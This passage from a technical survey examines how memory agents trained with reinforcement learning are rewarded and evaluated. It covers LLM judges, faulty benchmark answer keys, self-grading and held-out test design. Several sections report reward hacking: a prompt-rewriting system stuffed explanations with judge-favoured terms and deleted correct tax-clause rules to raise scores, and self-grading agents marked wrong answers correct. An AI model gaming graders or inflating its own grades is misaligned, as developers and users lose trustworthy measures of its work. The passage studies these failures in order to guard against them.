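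Memory systems often confuse outdated facts with current ones. On one of Shi and colleagues' test profiles, an existing system retrieved supporting evidence for 81% of the questions but answered only 43% correctly. Labelling each entry as current or outdated raised its accuracy to 73%. A reward that accepted outdated facts would do little to train a memory writer to track which facts are current.

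### What freezing a judge achieves

A frozen judge doesn't change during training, so a rising score can't come from the judge becoming more lenient. If one model both answered and graded, training could shift its grading in the agent's favour.

The agent still writes the text that the judge reads, so it can influence the verdict without changing the judge. As with a frozen reader, any weakness the agent finds remains for the rest of training.

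The judge in Wahi's prompt-rewriting system for contract review had such a weakness. It compared the agent's explanations with reference explanations and gave too much weight to particular terms. The program that rewrote the prompt then made the agent begin every explanation with a stock passage full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding defects. The judge also failed one explanation that agreed with the reference about the faulty clause, because a standard phrase was missing.

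A memory agent could plausibly learn this kind of trick through reinforcement learning. If the reader is frozen, the writer would have to do it indirectly, by phrasing its notes so that the reader repeats words that the judge scores highly. Nobody has shown a memory writer doing this.

The program that processes the judge's output is also part of the grader. In an early version of Wahi's system for improving a judge of code quality, one rewrite replaced the scoring instructions with a placeholder. The judge's output no longer contained any ratings, so the program gave everything a default score of 3 out of 5. Human ratings were close enough to 3 that the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken instructions as the best version. In reinforcement learning, a default score like this would benefit any poor answer that the judge failed to process, and giving 0 instead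 removes that benefit.

### How reliable judges are

Repeating the same judgments shows whether a judge is consistent. *EvalMem* (2026) uses GPT-5-mini to diagnose whether a memory system's wrong answers come from storing, retrieving or using information. Five runs on the same LoCoMo answers agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of at least 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. But a judge that made the same mistakes in every run would also score 1, so its judgments still need to be compared with human ones.

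A small comparison with human judgments can be misleading. Wahi's code-quality judge exactly matched the reference scores on 80% of the 15 software directories used to tune its instructions, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the 54 include the original 15, as they appear to, the judge matched 12 of those 15 and 16 of the other 39 (41%).

Part of that drop may come from the reference scores. Senior engineers scored the 15 directories, while a model adjusted to agree with them scored the other 39. Rating code on a five-point scale is also harder than checking a short answer against a gold answer, so a judge of memory questions should do better. In both cases, tuning a judge on a few examples and then measuring its agreement on the same examples can overstate how reliable it is.

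The code-quality judge also erred in a consistent direction. It gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a program that never released the memory it used and would eventually crash, while the human expert gave it 1. Another program silently discarded every error, and the judge praised this as defensive. Four rounds of rewriting the instructions produced no improvement. Having the judge write its explanation before its score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. Wahi considers this the only intervention that worked, but the gain was agreement on five more directories than in the previous round and only three more than with the original instructions.

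A judge can also fail because it doesn't see the relevant evidence. To check whether a memory system had stored a fact, *EvalMem* first has to find it in the memory bank. A search based only on the question missed 29.8% of the evidence known to be there, while a more thorough search that also used the original evidence missed 4.4%. A step reward based on the weaker search would often penalize a writer for facts it had stored correctly. It would also favour notes that repeat the likely wording of the question, whether or not they are better.

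### A judge combined with fixed labels

LazyMem limits the judge's influence by combining its scores with the action reward, which depends on the benchmark's fixed labels. The judge scores each kept message from 0 to 2 for faithfulness to the original and from 0 to 2 for usefulness:

message quality = 0, if faithfulness is 0

message quality = (faithfulness + usefulness) / 4, otherwise

reward = (1 − λ) × action reward + λ × average message quality

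The judge gives no reward for an invented message, however useful it looks. Yu and colleagues also checked the judge by having experts annotate examples blind. Such a check covers only the outputs the experts saw. Training may later produce outputs that the judge overrates, so developers should repeat the check on high-scoring outputs from late in training.

Even a judge that makes no mistakes can create the wrong incentive, because the formula gives an empty selection a quality score of 0. Suppose none of the eight messages in a window contains evidence. Dropping them all is correct and earns the full action reward of 1, but the quality term is 0. Keeping a word-for-word copy of one useless message lowers the action reward to 7/8 but raises the quality term to (2 + 0)/4, or 0.5, so it earns more overall whenever λ is above 0.2.

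This flaw follows from the formula but has not been observed. LazyMem passes very little text to the answering model, so the flaw evidently did not lead it to keep everything. Giving full quality marks for a correctly empty selection would remove the flaw.

### Faults in LoCoMo's answer key and scoring

The accuracy of exact rules depends on the answer key. For 446 of LoCoMo's 1,986 questions, the conversation doesn't contain the answer, so the agent should decline to answer. In *ATANT v1.1*, Tanguturi (2026) found that 444 of these 446 questions have an empty gold answer.

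According to Tanguturi, a scoring script distributed with the memory system Mem0 marks a response as wrong whenever the gold answer is empty. An agent that says it doesn't know scores 0, the same as one that invents an answer, so no response can be marked correct on about 22% of the benchmark. Tanguturi proposes a five-line correction.

The fault lies in one script and doesn't affect every LoCoMo result. Yan and colleagues leave out the questions without gold answers. *EvalMem* includes all 446 of them and has a judge decide whether the agent correctly declined to answer. Mem0's co-founder has also said that scores should cover only the other four categories.

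Tanguturi also criticizes substring matching. Gold answers in the largest category (841 questions) are often paraphrases, such as "self-care is important". Substring matching fails a short answer that expresses the same idea in different words, but passes a long answer that happens to contain the phrase. He points out that copying the conversation into the answer would score better than condensing it. As a training reward, substring matching would encourage the agent to keep everything, as long as the reader repeats what it is given. Yan and colleagues avoid this problem too, because they train with exact match and test with word overlap and a judge.

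Tanguturi promotes a rival benchmark, ATANT, from his own company, Kenotic Labs. Kenotic's system scored 96% on ATANT but was marked correct on only 42 of 476 LoCoMo questions, or 8.8%. He concludes that the two tests measure different things. The refusal fault can't explain most of the failures, since it affects only about a fifth of LoCoMo's questions. Substring matching may have rejected many correct answers, but the system may also have given many wrong ones. Reading the 434 failed answers would show how many were actually wrong. The faults he describes in the script don't depend on his explanation of the score.

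Some gold answers may also rest on weak evidence. One LoCoMo question asks whether John lives close to a beach or the mountains. Memory-R1's trained agent selected two memories and answered "beach", which Yan and colleagues count as correct. In one memory, John recalls taking pictures at the beach as a child, and in the other he shares a photo of his family at a beach. Neither memory includes where he lives. The full conversation may contain better evidence, but an agent with only those two memories could reasonably answer that it couldn't tell, and it would then score 0 under exact match.

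An agent with good memory should also decline to answer questions about information a user has asked it to forget. *RUMBA* (Shevtsova, Glebkina and colleagues, 2026), a Russian-language memory test with 1,543 questions, includes questions about information the user has told the assistant to delete. The correct reply is that there is no such information. There are many equally good ways to say this, so exact match would work badly. An agent that never stores anything would also pass these questions, so they are useful only alongside questions about facts it should have kept.

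### When agents grade themselves

An agent that learns outside a benchmark usually has no answer key and may have to grade its own work. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that store their past answers with a grade and consult them in later tasks. The agents' weights never change, and their memory lasts across tasks, unlike in the training episodes of Mem-α or MemAgent. The stored grade still works like a reward, because it affects which past answers the agent trusts.

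When the agents graded their own factual answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. The true answers were not established in the same way for all three, so these figures are not a ranking.

Errors of this kind can build up. Suppose an agent answers 40 of 100 questions incorrectly and accepts 41% of its wrong answers and 90% of its right ones. About 16 wrong and 54 right answers enter its memory as correct, so 23% of the trusted entries are wrong. If the agent imitates them, it makes more mistakes and stores more wrong entries. On a test of database queries, Asadolahi and colleagues estimated that the error rate rises by 0.38 times the share of trusted entries that are wrong. At that rate, the share in this example would rise from 23% to about 34% before levelling off.

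A separate, more capable judge did not solve the problem. Asadolahi and colleagues had several models regrade Claude Haiku's memory and then lowered the stored scores of entries that looked wrong. The table shows the correlation between the stored scores and actual correctness, where 1 is perfect.

| Basis for the correction | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|
| None (the agent's own grades) | 0.22 |
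| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.32 |
| Average of the three GPT models | 0.27 |
| A checker that looks up outside evidence | 0.81 |
| The true answers | 0.97 |

The regraders were fixed models from a different company, so neither freezing the judge nor separating it from the agent was enough. Asadolahi and colleagues explain that the models tend to make the same errors, which averaging their verdicts doesn't remove. The outside evidence made by far the largest difference. In training, the gold answer serves as that evidence, so a judge that has it should be much more reliable than one that relies on its own knowledge.

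Self-graded memories still helped a little. On the database test, agents answered 52.4% of the questions correctly without a memory, 54.0% with self-graded memories and 56.9% after a correction that used no gold answers. Inflated grades appear to have reduced the benefit of memory without eliminating it.

### Which errors training can exploit

A judge's mistakes do the least harm if they are equally likely whatever the agent does. If the judge accepts a fixed share of correct answers and a fixed share of wrong ones, then

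average score = share of wrong answers accepted + (share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted) × accuracy

As long as the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, greater accuracy still earns a higher average score. Like a weak reader, such a judge only shrinks the difference between good and bad attempts, and more attempts can make up for that. Mistakes that depend on the agent's behaviour can reverse the difference, as in this invented example, where the judge accepts 95% of correct answers:

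| Style of answer | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 70% | 20% | 0.725 |
| Long, judged equally strictly | 60% | 20% | 0.65 |
| Long, judged more leniently | 60% | 50% | 0.77 |

In the last row, training would favour long answers even though they are less accurate. More attempts would only make this preference more consistent. The judge's overall agreement rate with human graders would not reveal the problem, because it averages over both styles. Developers would need to compare how often the judge accepts different kinds of wrong answers, for instance grouped by length or use of stock phrases.

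If a question's only gold answer is wrong in some arbitrary way and no attempt happens to match it, every attempt scores 0 and the question provides no learning signal for group-relative training. The agent is more likely to hit on the wrong answer and learn it when the training set is small, like Memory-R1's 152 questions, because repeated passes over the same questions give it more chances to do so.

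Systematic label errors do more harm than random ones. In Wahi's contract system, a fault in processing human feedback labelled some defective clauses as acceptable. The agent correctly reported that one agreement lacked required tax clauses, but the label counted the report as a mistake. The program that rewrote the agent's prompt responded by deleting the prompt's rules about tax clauses, which raised the score by making the agent worse at its job.

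LoCoMo's refusal fault scores every attempt at an affected question 0, so training gets no signal from the questions that would otherwise penalise inventing an answer. Suppose an agent finds nothing in its memory, there is a 22% chance that the question has no answer, and a guess is right 10% of the time when it does have one. With correct scoring, declining earns 0.22 on average and guessing earns 0.78 × 0.1, or about 0.08. With the fault, declining earns 0 and guessing still earns about 0.08, so training favours guessing. Leaving the unanswerable questions out of training, as Yan and colleagues did, has much the same effect. Hy-Memory's trap questions, where the correct reply is that the memory has no record, restore some of the missing penalty.

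## What held-out tasks can and cannot show

Developers exclude a held-out task from training and use it only to test what the model learned. The test reveals behaviour that works only on the training tasks, but not a shortcut that works equally well on the held-out task. How to interpret a good score therefore depends on how the held-out task differs from the training tasks.

Hoarding is the clearest example. An agent that saves the complete text can use it to answer any question about that text, so it should transfer to new tasks better than an agent that saves only notes for the kinds of questions it expects. This assumes that the memory has room and the search can still find the evidence.

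| What is new in the test | What it can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Answers learned for particular training questions | Facts learned about the training documents, general knowledge, hoarding |
| Documents | Facts learned about the training documents | General knowledge, hoarding |
| Text length | Notes that fill up with junk, hoarding where memory is limited | Memorised answers, hoarding where memory can grow |
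| Subject | Reliance on knowledge of the training subject | Knowledge of the new subject from pretraining, hoarding |
| Kind of task | Notes that suit only the expected questions, answers in the style of one answer key | Hoarding |
| Memory system | Tricks that depend on one search program or storage format | Memorised answers, hoarding |

The table omits leaked answers because none of these changes reliably exposes them. A new task may lack the leak, but if it runs in the same environment, it probably has the same leak. "Held out" also usually means held out of reinforcement learning, so a public benchmark may still have been in the model's pretraining data.

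### Splitting one dataset

Yan and colleagues trained Memory-R1 on 152 questions from LoCoMo, kept 81 for validation and tested on the other 1,307. They describe this as a 1:1:8 split, but that ratio would put 154 questions in each of the two smaller parts, so it probably refers to conversations. If so, the test conversations were new to the agent. If the questions had been split at random, the agent could have trained on one question about Andrew's dogs and been tested on another.

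Wang and colleagues criticize this setup in the Mem-α paper because the conversations are fairly short, at less than about 26,000 tokens, and because training on part of the same dataset makes the test easier. The criticism is fair even if the split is by conversation. The test conversations still resemble the training ones in length and style, and their gold answers follow the same conventions. A reader that has learned those conventions scores higher even if the notes are no better.

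Yan and colleagues also tested the trained system on two other datasets without further training. These are the results on one of them, LongMemEval:

| Model | Measure | Before training | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Word overlap (F1) | 31.3 | 43.6 | 45.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Answers judged correct | 44.2% | 55.2% | 55.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Word overlap (F1) | 35.5 | 40.3 | 46.7 |
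| Qwen 2.5 7B | Answers judged correct | 53.2% | 47.4% | 57.8% |

The Llama model improved on every dataset and measure, but the Qwen model trained with PPO gave almost six points fewer correct answers after training, even though its word overlap rose. The developers nevertheless report consistent improvements across all datasets and measures. The Qwen model's habit of answering briefly probably carried over to the new dataset, while its accuracy did not. LongMemEval's gold answers are also short, so changing the dataset doesn't expose this habit unless the developers score the answers in more than one way.

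The test is also a weak measure of selection. Yan and colleagues used the "oracle" version of LongMemEval, which includes only the conversation sessions that contain the evidence, so the writer had little to leave out.

### Longer texts

Yu and colleagues trained MemAgent on texts of up to 60,000 tokens, for which it writes about 12 notes in a row. In the longest test, at 3.5 million tokens, it writes about 700. They built the tests from 128 HotpotQA questions, hiding the relevant articles in sets of 50 to 6,400 Wikipedia articles. The table compares the 14-billion-parameter agent with the model it was built on, used in two ways without further training. The model either read the text directly or received the eight articles that a search program found best matched the question.

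| Method | 7,000 tokens | 112,000 | 896,000 | 1.75 million | 3.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemAgent | 80.5% | 81.3% | 75.8% | 78.9% | 71.1% |
| Search for eight articles | 78.1% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 70.3% | 64.8% |
| Reading directly | 75.0% | 44.5% | 2.3% | – | – |

MemAgent answered 103 of the 128 questions correctly at the shortest length, 101 at 1.75 million tokens and 91 at 3.5 million. The seven-billion-parameter agent also answered 12 fewer questions correctly on the longest test than on the shortest, so a small decline at the end is probably real. Still, the agent clearly kept working far beyond its training length.

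In the search results, a system with no notes and no reinforcement learning was still within two questions of MemAgent at 896,000 tokens and fell clearly behind only beyond that length. A system can therefore maintain nearly flat accuracy over this range without learning to keep notes, at least when the extra text consists of separate articles, most of them unrelated to the question. A long novel, in which the same characters appear throughout, would probably be harder for both systems.

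Padding a text with distractors also does not test for memorised answers, because the questions and gold answers stay the same. Let *k* be the share of questions that the model can answer from its weights and *n* the chance that its notes are good enough to answer one of the others. Then

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *n*

Suppose that *n*, an agent's accuracy on questions whose answers it has not memorised, falls from 0.9 on short texts to 0.6 on long ones. If the agent has memorised nothing, its overall accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. If it has memorised half the answers, its overall accuracy falls only from 95% to 80%. Memorised answers make the agent look better at handling length than it is.

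Another result suggests that recall is not the main reason for MemAgent's flat curve. When the untrained model read 896,000 tokens directly, it got only three of the 128 questions right, so it apparently could not recall many of the answers. This evidence is weak, because an overloaded model may fail to give an answer it knows.

The better evidence comes from a test that hides a random number or a 36-character code in a long text. The model cannot have memorised a random code, yet the 14-billion-parameter agent reproduced 98% of the hidden items in texts of 512,000 tokens, after writing more than 100 notes, so it can clearly carry information over that distance. However, it knew from the start what to look for, so it only had to copy one item and needed little judgment about what mattered.

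Yu and colleagues also varied the position of the evidence in texts of up to 448,000 tokens. In one arrangement, half the evidence was at the very beginning and half at the very end, so the agent had to preserve the early evidence through every rewrite in between. Across the five arrangements, accuracy was never more than four points below its level with random placement. The Warrier episode, in which the key fact dropped out of a cluttered note at turn 290, is therefore probably not typical at these lengths.

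Mem-α's memory bank can grow with the text, so longer texts are a less demanding test for it than for an agent with a fixed-size memory. Its developers trained it on texts of at most 30,000 tokens and tested it on MemoryAgentBench, whose longest text has 474,000. The last column gives the score of a search program that passed the two best-matching chunks of the original text to the same reader.

| Test set | Text, in tokens | Memory, in tokens | Mem-α's score | Search only |
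|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on several documents | 474,000 | 323,000 | 0.680 | 0.450 |
| LongMemEval | 348,000 | 127,000 | 0.520 | 0.581 |
| NLU | 134,000 | 142,000 | 0.710 | 0.650 |
| Banking77 | 128,000 | 133,000 | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| Clinic150 | 131,000 | 18,000 | 0.730 | 0.700 |
| Summaries of novels | 181,000 | 19,000 | 0.129 | 0.065 |

Mem-α scored about the same on Clinic150 and Banking77, which both ask the reader to classify new sentences from labelled examples. But the writer kept only 14% as much text as Clinic150 contained, and more text than Banking77 contained, a difference that can't be seen from the scores alone. Wang and colleagues take the good results on long texts as a sign that the agent learned general principles of memory management. That is plausible for Clinic150 and the novels, but on the document questions the agent may have done well largely because it kept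 two thirds of the text.

### New subjects and kinds of task

Yu and colleagues trained MemAgent mostly on questions about Wikipedia articles and also tested it on other material. On NarrativeQA, which asks about stories, the 14-billion-parameter agent scored 25.0%, compared with 20.0% for the original model reading the text directly. On Qasper, which asks about research papers, the scores were 26.0% and 20.5%. The gain was larger on MuSiQue, a set of Wikipedia questions that each combine several facts, where accuracy rose from 39% to 52%.

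The gains may be smaller on stories and papers because part of the improvement came from knowing Wikipedia or from practice with this type of question. Or questions about a plot may be harder to answer from brief notes. Each of these sets seems to have 200 questions, so a gain of five points is only ten questions. The results don't identify the cause, just as they don't for the drop in MemAgent's advantage on ConvMem's second dataset.

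Yu and colleagues also had MemAgent write summaries, a task that its training did not reward. On government reports, the larger agent's average score rose from 19.0 to 21.8. This score measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the agent's summary. It doesn't penalize extra text, so longer summaries have an advantage, and the gain may not reflect better selection of content.

Mem-α's writer may have trained on some of the test examples in MemoryAgentBench, which would make the benchmark a less strict test than it appears. The paper calls this separate benchmark out-of-distribution, but Wang and colleagues built two of their training sets, TREC-C and NLU, by dividing up its material. The TREC-F test set uses the same collection of questions as TREC-C, with finer categories.

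This overlap doesn't seem to have raised the scores much. Mem-α scored higher than the search program by 0.02 on TREC-C and 0.06 on NLU, and by 0.03 on the unrelated Clinic150. The gain on TREC-F was 0.20, but that dataset's many narrow categories may make a search limited to two chunks unusually weak, so the larger gain isn't clear evidence that the overlap helped.

New tasks exposed a weakness in a version of Mem-α trained with a larger penalty on memory length (a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.05). On TREC-C, its writer scored 0.81 while keeping only 3,000 of 124,000 tokens, whereas the normal version kept almost all of them and scored 0.71. The larger penalty looks better on this result alone, but the same writer scored 0.02 on Banking77 and 0.14 on Clinic150.

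The failure probably has more to do with the number of categories than with the novelty of the subject. TREC-C has six categories, which a few lines of notes can describe, while Banking77 has 77 and Clinic150 has 150. On NLU, which has 68 categories, the writer scored only 0.27 even though its training included similar material. A held-out set therefore has to vary how much the writer needs to remember, since replacing one six-category task with another would not have revealed the problem.

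A different Wang and colleagues trained CMI-Mem only on LongMemEval. They argue that a writer rewarded for answering factual questions learns to store facts and may do badly when it has to support a summary or a recommendation. Their reward for new information doesn't depend on any question, so it should transfer better. The four-billion-parameter CMI-Mem scored 72.1% on LoCoMo, compared with 68.1% for MemBuilder, which they retrained on the same data. On MemoryAgentBench, CMI-Mem led by 11 points, and the table shows where this lead came from.

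| Part of MemoryAgentBench | MemBuilder 4B | CMI-Mem 4B | MemBuilder 8B | CMI-Mem 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts | 66.3 | 70.5 | 67.0 | 71.4 |
| Classifying from examples | 4.2 | 83.6 | 68.2 | 85.8 |
| Recommending | 15.3 | 12.7 | 16.1 | 16.1 |
| Understanding long texts | 32.1 | 35.0 | 35.7 | 38.6 |
| Replacing outdated facts | 32.2 | 31.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 |
| Overall | 35.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 | 56.7 |

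Classification counts for one eighth of the overall score, so the 79-point difference there accounts for about ten of the 11 points overall. The information reward is probably not the main reason for the classification difference, because CMI-Mem's links to the original dialogue gave even the untrained, prompted version a large lead on this task. MemBuilder's score also rose from 4 to 68 with a larger model, which suggests something specific went wrong with the smaller one.

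The results are mixed on the tasks that should show the clearest benefit if the argument is right. The smaller CMI-Mem did slightly worse than MemBuilder at recommending and slightly better at understanding long texts. Wang and colleagues note that this comparison covers whole systems. They tested the reward separately only on LongMemEval, the benchmark used for training, so there is no direct evidence yet that the reward improves transfer.

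MemoryAgentBench also isn't entirely new to CMI-Mem, because one of its fact-finding sets comes from LongMemEval. That set has a weight of only one sixteenth in the overall score. Benchmarks borrow from one another, so developers need to check where the individual texts come from as well as the benchmark's name.

The questions about outdated facts show a practical problem with using altered facts to test for memorised answers. MemoryAgentBench plants facts that contradict what a model may have learned in training. Wang and colleagues warn that their reader, Qwen3.7-Max, can override these facts with its own knowledge, so a writer can lose points for correct notes. They left out a harder version of the test because the reader could tell that the facts were made up. Invented people and places would avoid this conflict because the reader has no prior knowledge of them.

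### Choosing a checkpoint

A test set stops being held out once developers use it to make choices. They usually save many versions of the model during training, called checkpoints, and then pick one. If they pick the checkpoint with the best test score, they are selecting partly for luck, so that score tends to overstate how well the model will do on new tasks.

MemAgent's tests are a convenient size for an example. With 128 questions and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance deviation, is

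√(0.8 × 0.2 / 128) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 points

Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints, each with a true accuracy of 80%. If their chance deviations are independent and roughly normally distributed, the best of the 20 will on average score 1.87 standard errors, or 6.6 points, too high. The developer would report about 86.6%, but the chosen checkpoint would average 80% on new questions.

Independence is an extreme assumption, because checkpoints from one training run tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Suppose instead that every checkpoint answers the same 70% of the questions correctly, fails on the same 10%, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 20%. The typical deviation between checkpoints is then 2.0 points, and choosing the best of 20 adds about 3.7 points. That is still more than many improvements reported in papers on memory agents. The calculation applies to any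 test of this size and is not evidence that Yu and colleagues selected MemAgent this way.

The remedy is to choose a checkpoint on one set of questions and report its result on another. Mem-α's developers chose theirs on validation data that resembled the training data, so MemoryAgentBench did not influence the choice. The validation set can be fairly small without inflating the final score. With 81 validation questions, as in Memory-R1, and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is 5.4 points, so a developer could easily choose a mediocre checkpoint that scored well by luck. That luck would not carry over to the test questions.

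Training reward is a poor substitute for a validation set because it depends on the order of the tasks. CMI-Mem's training moves from easier to harder conversations, and Wang and colleagues found that the average reward sometimes dropped even as the model improved. A developer who picked the checkpoint with the highest training reward might get one from an earlier, easier stage and miss a better one from later in training.

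Scores also vary between training runs of the same method, with a standard deviation of about three points for CAMG-RL. If runs varied as much on a test with 128 questions, the two sources of chance together would give a single run a standard error of about 4.6 points. For the difference between two methods, each trained once, the standard error could be as high as 6.5 points, though it would be lower if both answered the same questions.

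Memory-R1 reports that the Qwen 7B model trained with GRPO answered 61.5% of LoCoMo questions correctly in the paper's main comparison, but 57.5% in a comparison of model sizes. The untrained model scored 58.4% in the comparison of sizes, so whether training helped this model answer more questions correctly depends on which result one uses.

### Holding everything out together

A sound protocol would use test material that is new in several ways, along with a few measurements that new material can't replace. The test documents would describe invented people and events and be written after training had ended, which rules out memorised answers and solutions published on the web. They would be longer than the training texts and cover other subjects. Some questions would require isolated facts and others broad summaries. If users normally ask questions after the writer has read the documents,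 the writer would not see the test questions while reading.

The writer's notes would then go to a search program and a reader that played no part in the writer's training. The developers would report accuracy and the size of the memory, and compare the score with that of a full copy of the text. They would choose the checkpoint in advance and repeat the training several times.

If a test changes the length, the subject and the reader at once and the score falls from 75% to 50%, nobody can tell which change caused the drop. Developers would also need tests that change one thing at a time, as Yu and colleagues did with length and the position of the evidence.

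None of the four systems in this section meets the whole standard. MemAgent comes closest on length, and its tests include answers that the model can't have memorised, but the model sees the question while reading and answers from its own notes. Mem-α hides the questions and reports the size of its memory, but some of its test material overlaps with its training data, and it uses the same search program and reader in training and testing. Memory-R1 is tested on new datasets without retraining, but its writer is still paired with the reader it trained with. CMI-Mem covers the widest range of tasks, but it uses Qwen3.7-Max to answer and judge the questions in both its tests and its reward.

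Hy-Memory's test in EverMemOS supplies one of the missing pieces, an unfamiliar memory system, but not an unfamiliar reader.
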